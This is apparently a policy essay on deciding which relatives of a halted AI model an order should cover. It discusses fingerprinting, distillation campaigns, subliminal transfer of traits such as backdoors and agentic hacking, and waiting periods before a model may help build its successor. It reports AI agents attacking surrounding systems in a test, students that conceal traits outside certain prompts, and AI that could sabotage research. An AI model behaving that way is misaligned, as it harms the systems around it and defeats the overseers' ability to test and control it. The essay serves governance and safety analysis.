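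Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to 41 fine-tuned descendants of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The test needs more queries when a model has since trained on much more data. One OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the stretch of data whose order they tested, and they needed 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 10⁻⁴. The test also works when the company returns only text, without probabilities.

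Identifying a model from text it has already produced is harder. One version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the original developer has to retrain the last part of its model several times on reshuffled data for comparison. In small-scale trials, the second version stopped working after moderate fine-tuning.

Simpler tests compare the answers of two models directly. *One Token Is Enough*, published in July 2026, builds a fingerprint from the single tokens that a model returns. The paper reports an error rate of 7.3% at the cutoff where missed matches and false matches are equally common. At that rate, its 27,060 comparisons between different models would produce nearly 2,000 false matches.

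The fingerprint of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, matched that of an open Qwen model as closely as two fingerprints of the same model usually match. The paper presents this as a statistical finding that may have a benign explanation. It also reports that fingerprinting failed to identify one of NVIDIA's documented Llama descendants, which looked more like Qwen than like any Llama model because heavy post-training had overwritten the signal.

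Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. An inspector could reasonably use an output fingerprint to choose which models to investigate, but a halt should not depend on it.

### Records made during training

A developer's run log is most useful to an inspector if it records the starting checkpoint, the training data in order, and the computation used. The developer can also sign its checkpoints by calculating a short code from each file, signing and dating the code, and depositing it with an outside body. The code would change if anyone altered a single weight, so an inspector can later confirm that a checkpoint existed on that date and hasn't changed since. With enough computing power, the inspector could also rerun a short stretch of training to see whether it leads from one checkpoint to the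 next.

A signature can't reveal a run that the developer left out of the logs. An auditor with inside access could look for one by comparing the logs with the total use of the developer's chips, searching its storage and questioning its engineers. If Alder's chips had performed 6×10²⁶ FLOP of training and the logs covered only 4×10²⁶, Alder would have to explain the difference.

| Evidence | What an inspector needs | What weakens it |
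|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | both models' weights | major changes to the network, very heavy retraining |
| Training-order test | M's data order and many queries to the suspect model | long further training, too few queries |
| Output fingerprint | answers from both models to the same prompts | heavy post-training, similar training data |
| Training records | logs, signed checkpoints and inside access | missing or false entries |

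Records and tests work best together. If Alder logged that a model began from random weights, an inspector could check this by comparing the model with M. Such checks can expose honest mistakes as well as lies. The developers of one Pythia model wrote in its documentation that they had removed duplicates from its training data, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found very strong evidence that the developers had used the version with duplicates.

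The training-order test depends on a record of the training order, which the developer should deposit before any dispute begins. Otherwise Alder could see a competitor's answers and then write down an order that fits them. Developers may not want to disclose all their training data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles.

A developer can also settle the question by admitting that it built on another model. In early 2024 a model called Miqu leaked from the French company Mistral, and Mistral's chief executive acknowledged that the company had trained it from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed this from the weights. The makers of Cogito v2.1 had already documented that they started from a DeepSeek base model when *One Token Is Enough* found the resemblance. But Mistral and Cogito's makers had much less to lose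 from disclosure than Alder would during a halt.

Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake their tool could make, so it reports a match only when its confidence is at least 90%. That is sensible for a public tool that could be used to accuse a company of copying. In a halt, missing a dangerous related model may be worse than a false accusation. An official could treat a match at a lower cutoff as grounds for inspecting the training records, but require stronger evidence before ordering anyone to stop.

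### Which of Alder's relatives the tests can find

Weight tests can identify the first four of M's relatives because the early checkpoint, the sibling, the continued model and the licensed copy all share M's random start and much of its training. The continued model has had the most further training, equal to 40% of M's computation, but Llemma was still easy to identify after a similar proportion of further training. The training-order test could identify the licensed copy even if the licensee refused to hand over its weights.

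These tests can't establish which model came first. Zhu and colleagues' test can't distinguish a parent and its descendant from two descendants of the same parent, so it would connect the sibling to M without showing that both came from Alder's base model. This matters if the halt covers only models made from M, but not if it covers everything with shared weight ancestry. In the first case, an inspector needs the dates and starting points in Alder's logs.

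A weight test can't detect the student's link to M if Alder started the student from new random weights, however much it learned from M's answers. The successor, the M-designed model and the ex-staff model also count as unrelated under this test, because none contains M's weights. The test could still help the former staff, since a high p-value would support, but not prove, their claim that they had not taken M's weights.

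The one unusual exception is a successor that Alder began from exactly the same random numbers as M. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models using two random starts and two sets of data. Models matched only when they shared a random start, regardless of their training data. This test could therefore identify the successor as a relative of M, although it had inherited nothing that M learned. Reusing M's data order could also produce a match in the training-order test. An inspector would find the reason for either match in Alder's logs, which would also be the main evidence of M's work on the M-designed model.

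## The 2026 distillation campaigns and models trained on another model's outputs

Comparing weights can't connect M to a student that started from its own random weights. Whether a halt should cover such a student depends on what it learned from M. In 2025 and 2026, Chinese companies collected answers from American models on a huge scale, which is evidence that developers value this kind of training. Laboratory experiments give more exact evidence of what students learn. In some of them, students acquired a teacher's traits from data in which a reader would see no sign of them.

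### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. In the older form of distillation, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Training reduces a number called the loss, which at each step is

loss = Σ p_T(v) × [ln p_T(v) − ln p_S(v)].

The sum runs over every token v, p_T is the teacher's probability for that token, and p_S is the student's. The loss is zero when the two models agree completely.

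Suppose M is the teacher and the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". M gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02, while the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The loss is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.30) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.23. As training reduces this loss, the student learns that Canberra is the best answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

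An outsider usually gets only M's text. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) gives the loss in this case as −ln p_S(v) for the token M wrote, averaged over M's answers. If M wrote "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51, and the student learns nothing from that answer about how M ranks Sydney and Melbourne. Over many answers, M would write "Sydney" 8% of the time, and the average loss would differ from the matching loss only by a constant that depends on M. Both methods teach the same thing in the long run, but training on text takes many more answers. Alder and its licensee hold M's weights and can read its probabilities, so they could train a student more efficiently than a rival who buys answers.

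Defining a student as a model "trained on M's text" would miss two other ways a model can learn from M. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and M supplies only its probabilities for each token. In the second method, M grades the student's attempts, and the developer uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student trains on its own text in both cases, so the definition should also cover M's probabilities and grades.

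A small student has too few parameters to match a large teacher everywhere, so the choice of prompts largely determines which abilities it keeps. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, concludes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller system. This limit does little to protect a halt, because a developer who wants M's hacking ability will send M hacking problems. The student could lack most of M's knowledge of history and still be above the trigger.

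### The campaigns against American models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
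| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

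OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and used disguised third-party routers to get around its restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract a model's reasoning, but did not name the developer behind it. All three American companies have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and outsiders can't check their logs.

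The US government responded mainly with warnings. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day, in a memorandum, the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October the administration had still not blacklisted any company over distillation, Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

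In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the closest thing to an official list of which models were trained on which other models' outputs. The advisory names six developers and many of the models involved. For example, it states that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use.

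The advisory is too imprecise to establish which models were trained on which others' outputs. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names. An order against models trained on GPT-5's outputs would need to specify which version of R1 it covered.

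### How much capability the students gained

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the gains were substantial. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. By another estimate, DeepSeek used only about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune R1. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted total would be far larger than R1's fine-tuning set.

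But the three developers collected different amounts. The estimate implies about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax collected at least 120 billion tokens, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges came to only 1.4 to 3.8 billion, less than R1's fine-tuning set. CNAS's comparison is therefore persuasive for MiniMax and Moonshot but much weaker for DeepSeek, at least for the exchanges Anthropic detected.

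Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, an essay on the Institute for Law & AI's website, similarly points out that DeepSeek made far fewer requests than the other two and still built some of China's strongest models. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's distillation may have been closer to ordinary industry practice, and notes that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

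Sokhansanj also rejects describing distillation as model theft, because the distiller never obtains the weights or source code. Copyright generally doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship, and trade-secret law is a poor fit because anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Using false identities to get around a ban may still violate computer-fraud law. These arguments matter for deciding who owes damages, but the student model's capabilities are what matter for a halt, and those are the same whether or not its developer lied to get the answers.

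CNAS concedes that nobody has measured the gain from distillation directly, because that would mean training a leading Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It infers the gain from indirect evidence, such as the effort that companies in a competitive market put into these campaigns. MiniMax's quick switch to a new teacher supports that inference. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) later added support, reporting that the Chinese developer Z.AI had missed the planned November release of its next flagship partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. But that claim comes from one anonymous source, and two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, along with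 engineering, algorithms and data.

The evidence probably justifies presuming that a student has improved somewhat at the skills its developer targeted, but it doesn't justify presuming that the student is as capable as its teacher.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also acquire traits unrelated to the subject of its training data, and called this subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student on them. The student had never seen the instruction, but it often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B. The trait generally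 passed only when the teacher and student had started from the same model.

A simplified version of their mathematical explanation shows why the starting point matters. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how the model's answers about numbers respond to small changes in weights. The teacher's answers then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

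Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the data is about. A student that started from different weights has a different matrix, and its step has no fixed relation to the teacher's change. The result concerns only the direction of small steps, so it doesn't guarantee the student will acquire the trait.

Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They found that the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attributed the peak at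 intermediate sizes to the choice of learning rate. When they tuned the rate for each size, the smallest additions passed on the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest addition answered "cat" 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the trait, but it needed far more data.

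Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which kinds of shared origin matter. They trained students on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no such preference. Most of the models had only 160 million parameters. The table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median rise in that probability in those runs.

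| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but transfer without one is much weaker. In OLMo, a second family of models, sharing only a random start helped no more than sharing only the training data. Starting from the same trained weights made much more difference in both families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer between different models is weaker because the teacher's trait corresponds partly to a direction in its internal activity that is specific to that model.

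*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the process that passes on a harmless fondness for owls can also pass on a hidden backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to hack while working as an agent. The results depended heavily on the exact setup. Traits can also pass between unrelated models, more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a teacher model with a favourite country or religion answered everyday requests, and filters removed every answer that mentioned the favourite. Student models from other families still picked up the preference, apparently because the remaining answers held faint clues to it that people and other models could often find.

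### When bad behaviour prompts the halt

If Alder halts M over its hacking ability, it could reasonably exempt a student trained only on M's answers to customers. The subject of the training data matters less if Alder halts M because it attacked the computers around it during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. M's answers to customers might then pass on the tendency to attack if the student started from M's base model, and removing every mention of hacking would not reliably prevent this.

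The students at greatest risk share weights with M, so a halt on everything with weight ancestry already covers them. A narrower halt on only the models made from M's own weights would leave out the sibling. It should include the sibling if Alder post-trained it on M's outputs, even harmless ones. A student built on an unrelated company's model is a smaller risk. OpenAI's Astra was trained partly on GPT-5.6's outputs but did not share GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to attack surrounding systems. This is consistent with the smaller risk, though other differences in training could also explain it.

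Alder would also find it hard to clear such a student by testing it. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instructions. In one setup, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with those instructions but in only 12.9% without them, close to the 8.9% for a model that had not been fine-tuned. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but put the teacher's animal into everyday stories. A student could likewise pass Alder's test for attacks and behave differently in another setting.

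A student can be trained on one model's probabilities over text that another model wrote. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes students that learned this way from a misaligned teacher, using harmless text. Transfer was strongest when the text came from the teacher's own model family, but it was still substantial when the text came from other families. Alder's logs would therefore have to record both the model that supplied the probabilities and the model that wrote the text.

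### Where a rule could draw the line

The student in the Alder example could be many different models. Consider three versions, none of which shares weights with M:

- A customer-service student trains on 2 million of M's answers to customers and nothing else.
- A hacking student trains on 5,000 of M's worked solutions to hacking problems, mixed with 10 million other examples.
- A web-trained model learns from a general crawl of the internet that happens to contain 3 million of M's answers.

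The table shows which of them would fall under each of four simple rules, and adds a fifth rule that combines some of the others' features. The figures of 10% and 100,000 are only illustrations.

| Rule | Customer-service student | Hacking student | Web-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of M's outputs | covered | covered | covered |
| M's outputs exceed 10% of post-training data | covered | missed, at 0.05% | missed |
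| More than 100,000 of M's answers | covered | missed | covered |
| Tests find the dangerous ability | not covered without it | covered after training | covered only if it has the ability |
| Deliberate use in the dangerous area, until tests clear the model | not covered | covered from the start | not covered |

A rule against any use of M's outputs in training is easy to state, but it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. It would be most defensible when the halt is over M's behaviour and the new model shares weights with M, because data that looks harmless can then pass on that behaviour.

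The share of a model's training data that comes from another model depends on which training stages are counted. In 2024, according to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example had 1,000 tokens and the base model had trained on 10 trillion, the examples would be about a millionth of all the training data but all of the data in the last stage. A developer could also reduce the share at any stage by adding irrelevant material.

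Counting answers avoids that trick, but the count must include all the answers a developer collected, across every account. The accounts in Anthropic's disclosure averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a limit per account would have missed most of the activity. A rule should also specify whether translations count separately, since the Shanghai researchers more than doubled their number of examples partly by making them bilingual.

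The amount of information in each sample also varies. When Tang and colleagues trained student models on a teacher's probabilities, repeating a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Feng and colleagues, who trained on text alone, found that repeating a small set could not replace new examples. A limit on samples that include probabilities should therefore be much lower than a limit on plain text. But these experiments measured preferences, and nobody has established how many answers it takes to pass on a dangerous ability.

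A capability test comes closest to the purpose of the halt, but it can detect the ability only after the student has acquired it. The fifth rule therefore presumes that a student is a relative if its developer knowingly trained it on M's text, probabilities or grades in the area that prompted the halt. The developer could then seek an exemption by showing that a small trial version had not gained the ability. The rule resembles New York's original distillation clause, which also combined the use of a larger model with a comparison of capabilities, but it would apply before the full training run. A small minimum number of answers would exclude trivial uses. The rule's weakness is that it depends on intent, so Alder would have to record where each dataset came from and why its engineers chose it.

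### Public text and students that belong to strangers

If M was on sale before the halt, its users will have posted its answers on websites, in code repositories and in forums. Any model later trained on a crawl of the internet will learn from some of those answers. A rule against any training on M's answers would cover the successor for this reason alone, and if it applied to everyone, it would eventually cover most new models in the industry. Alder could restrict itself to crawls from before M's release, but its models would have no information about later events. It could search newer crawls for answers in M's logs, but it would miss any that people had edited or had obtained from the licensed copy.

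Exempting incidental web text is the better choice. M's answers would be a tiny part of a general crawl, and the experiments suggest that hidden traits pass only weakly between models with different starting weights. The exemption should not cover published collections of M's answers. Otherwise Alder could post a million of M's hacking solutions, download them and call them public data. The exemption should also exclude outputs from a known student of M, since other developers can distil the student in turn, as CNAS points out. If Alder never released M, this problem hardly arises, because M's outputs exist only in Alder's own data stores.

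A student model trained by an unrelated developer is harder to deal with because an order addressed to Alder doesn't bind that developer. If the halt stops training but leaves M on sale, rivals can keep training students on M's outputs while Alder can't. The order should therefore require Alder to restrict access to those outputs, either by withdrawing M or by detecting and blocking distillation.

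Detection depends mostly on patterns across accounts, since each request can look innocent. Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It can't see all use of its models, because customers also reach them through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, promises not to share users' inputs and outputs with model providers. Anthropic has also stopped users of its newest models from editing the conversation around Claude's recorded reasoning, which is a known way to extract training data.

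The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. This can also mislead legitimate users flagged by mistake. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for a similar hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 and began visibly sending flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Alder could do the same with M, provided the older model wasn't an early checkpoint or sibling of M, because the answers of such a model might teach a student model nearly as much as M's would.

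These measures can't retrieve answers that a stranger has already saved. MiniMax could keep training on its 13 million exchanges however well Anthropic protected its later models. A government could order a company within its jurisdiction to stop using such data, but it would first have to know that the company had it. Alder's records of who queried M might be the only evidence.

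## Anthropic's waiting period before a new model may help build the next

A model can also shape a later one by doing research that helps build it, even if the later model contains none of its weights and never trains on its answers. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would make a developer that had trained a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version itself. Both rules restrict what a developer does with a finished model, so nobody has to work out afterwards how much it contributed to the next one.

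### The proposal and the trial

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for a law on frontier AI. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. The central passage, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), describes self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the other end, a model would build its successor without human help, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

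The waiting period is meant to separate the two. Until it ends, a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could make the wait substantially longer.

In its own trial, Anthropic will not use any new model that advances the frontier for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for the first 14 days after training. Safety and security teams can use the model immediately, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who also notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too.

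Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

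Anthropic's six-week waiting period was separate from its pause in releases, which it tied to improving its classifiers against misuse, though CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a release delay. Anthropic had also restricted internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That restriction is the closest thing to a real precedent for the waiting period.

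### A 60-day wait at Alder

Amodei's wording has the wait begin "after training", but developers often keep training a model after they have begun to use it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more exact version. The developer would file a checkpoint's hash, the kind of short code used in signing checkpoints, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days, the company could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

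Suppose the wait is 60 days and Alder files M's hash on day 0. Its safety staff can test M immediately, but the engineers planning M's successor have to keep using the previous model. On day 20 Alder begins two more weeks of reinforcement learning on M, which the rule allows because training a checkpoint further doesn't count as using it. The result has different weights, so Alder files a new hash on day 34. The engineers can use the original M from day 60 and the improved version from day 94.

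A lineage-bound halt would forbid those two weeks of training. The post rejects the idea of also blocking further training, for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each one stopped their work, and they would keep finding better methods during the wait, which could produce a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. The second problem also applies to a halt, because Alder's researchers can keep improving their methods while M's training is frozen.

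The post includes an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage and Alder has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor can release that single checkpoint early for that purpose.

### Barred uses and who classifies them

Anthropic's trial bars "research aimed at" capability, so whether work is allowed depends on the researchers' purpose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, judge work by its effects instead. They count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. They wrote this test for limits on research computation, but suggest that the same records could be used to verify a waiting period. The table applies these two tests and annawang's stricter one to work that M might do at Alder during the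 wait.

| M's work | Barred if aimed at capability | Barred if it raises capability | Barred unless it is safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the successor's architecture | barred | barred | barred |
| Writing training tasks that reward honest reporting | allowed as safety work | barred if the tasks also make models more capable | barred |
| Finding security flaws in Alder's computing clusters | allowed | allowed | barred |
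| Drafting contracts for Alder's lawyers | allowed | allowed | barred |
| Attempting hacking tests under supervision | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The strictest test is the easiest to check, since any use of M outside the safety team is a violation. The test of purpose is the hardest, because an inspector has to establish why somebody asked M a question. The test of effects avoids that problem but requires predicting what the work will lead to. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is difficult and there are many edge cases.

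The proposed method for classifying work begins with a log of everything the company runs on its chips. For each internal use of a model, the log would record the model, the user, the number of tokens and any research jobs the model launched. For each research job, it would record the code, the datasets and the agent that started it. The company would classify the entries using AI and human reviewers, and an outside auditor would check the results. Every two weeks, the company could publish a summary with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as unrelated to capability. Much of this logging is already feasible. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research workload in which a model produces output.

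Even a rule that never mentions computation needs these records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Dean and Larsen believe that thorough auditing could keep the error in a company's accounts to about 6%, even if the company were trying to cheat. That may be accurate enough for a limit on total research computation, but a much smaller amount of hidden computation could defeat a ban on M's research, because M might need very little to come up with one good design.

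### What embedded evaluators could see

CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) compares such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. During a waiting period, an evaluator with this access could read M's transcripts, ask engineers which model they were using and compare their answers with the logs.

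METR's recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of the limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal test results, staff surveys, and figures on computation and staffing. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

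METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the cuts. In a halt, evaluators would need a way to give the full evidence to a regulator, who could keep it secret from Alder's competitors.

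The evaluators may disagree with the company about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A waiting period raises the same kind of question whenever a developer must decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

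### The earlier nine-month version

In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This would slow progress and also delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or train the next model to share their own goals.

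The difference between the two waits is large compared with the time between model releases. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. If each model finished training just before its release, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep researchers one or two releases behind the newest model, and a nine-month wait would keep them five or six behind.

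A rule based only on a model's age would also stop Alder from using a new but harmless model, such as a small one that sorts researchers' files. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) offers an alternative that would let a company use any model no more capable than those it had trained the required number of months before. It also describes a "freeze", which bars a company from using any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research, however old the model is.

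The restriction could apply only inside the company or also to customers. If it applies only inside and Alder sells access to M during the wait, a competitor can use M for AI research while Alder's own engineers can't. Restricting customers too would remove that disadvantage, but Alder would have to detect AI research among millions of customers' requests.

### How much time the rules would buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of these waiting periods. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions. They assume that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement in an AI model, which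 Lifland calls generous. The proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day wait, if a company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

A second estimate comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's latest model of rapid AI progress. It finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock attribute the small effect to researchers continuing to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

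A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that research at Alder runs at speed s₁ with the previous model's help and s₂ with M's. If Alder waits W days to use M, it loses

W × (1 − s₁/s₂) days.

If the previous model makes research 1.8 times as fast as unaided work and M makes it twice as fast, a 60-day wait sets Alder back 60 × (1 − 1.8/2) = 6 days. If M makes it four times as fast, the wait sets Alder back 33 days. The wait therefore slows Alder most after a large jump in capability, when evaluators most need the time. Repeated waits add up, and each one also postpones the models that would have accelerated later research.

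Häggström's rougher calculation assumes the opposite, that no progress happens during each wait. Six generations of models would then give 6 × 14 = 84 days before AI became uncontrollable. Häggström considers this pitifully small and thinks the true number of generations may be lower.

Lifland expects the pretraining delay to matter even less, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Presumably the researchers improve their methods during the delay, so the January run makes up for most of the lost time. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since a delay can make Anthropic fall behind its competitors without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

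A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's announcement alone, but they could from records of planned and actual chip use.

For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that capping research at 15% of a company's computation would gain about a year.

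### Small increments and the safety exception

A company could avoid the proposed wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a model counts as significantly more capable if it scores at least 10 points higher on some index, and Alder's researchers are using a model that scores 100. Alder trains models that score 104, 108 and 112. If the rule compares each model with the one before it, Alder never has to wait.

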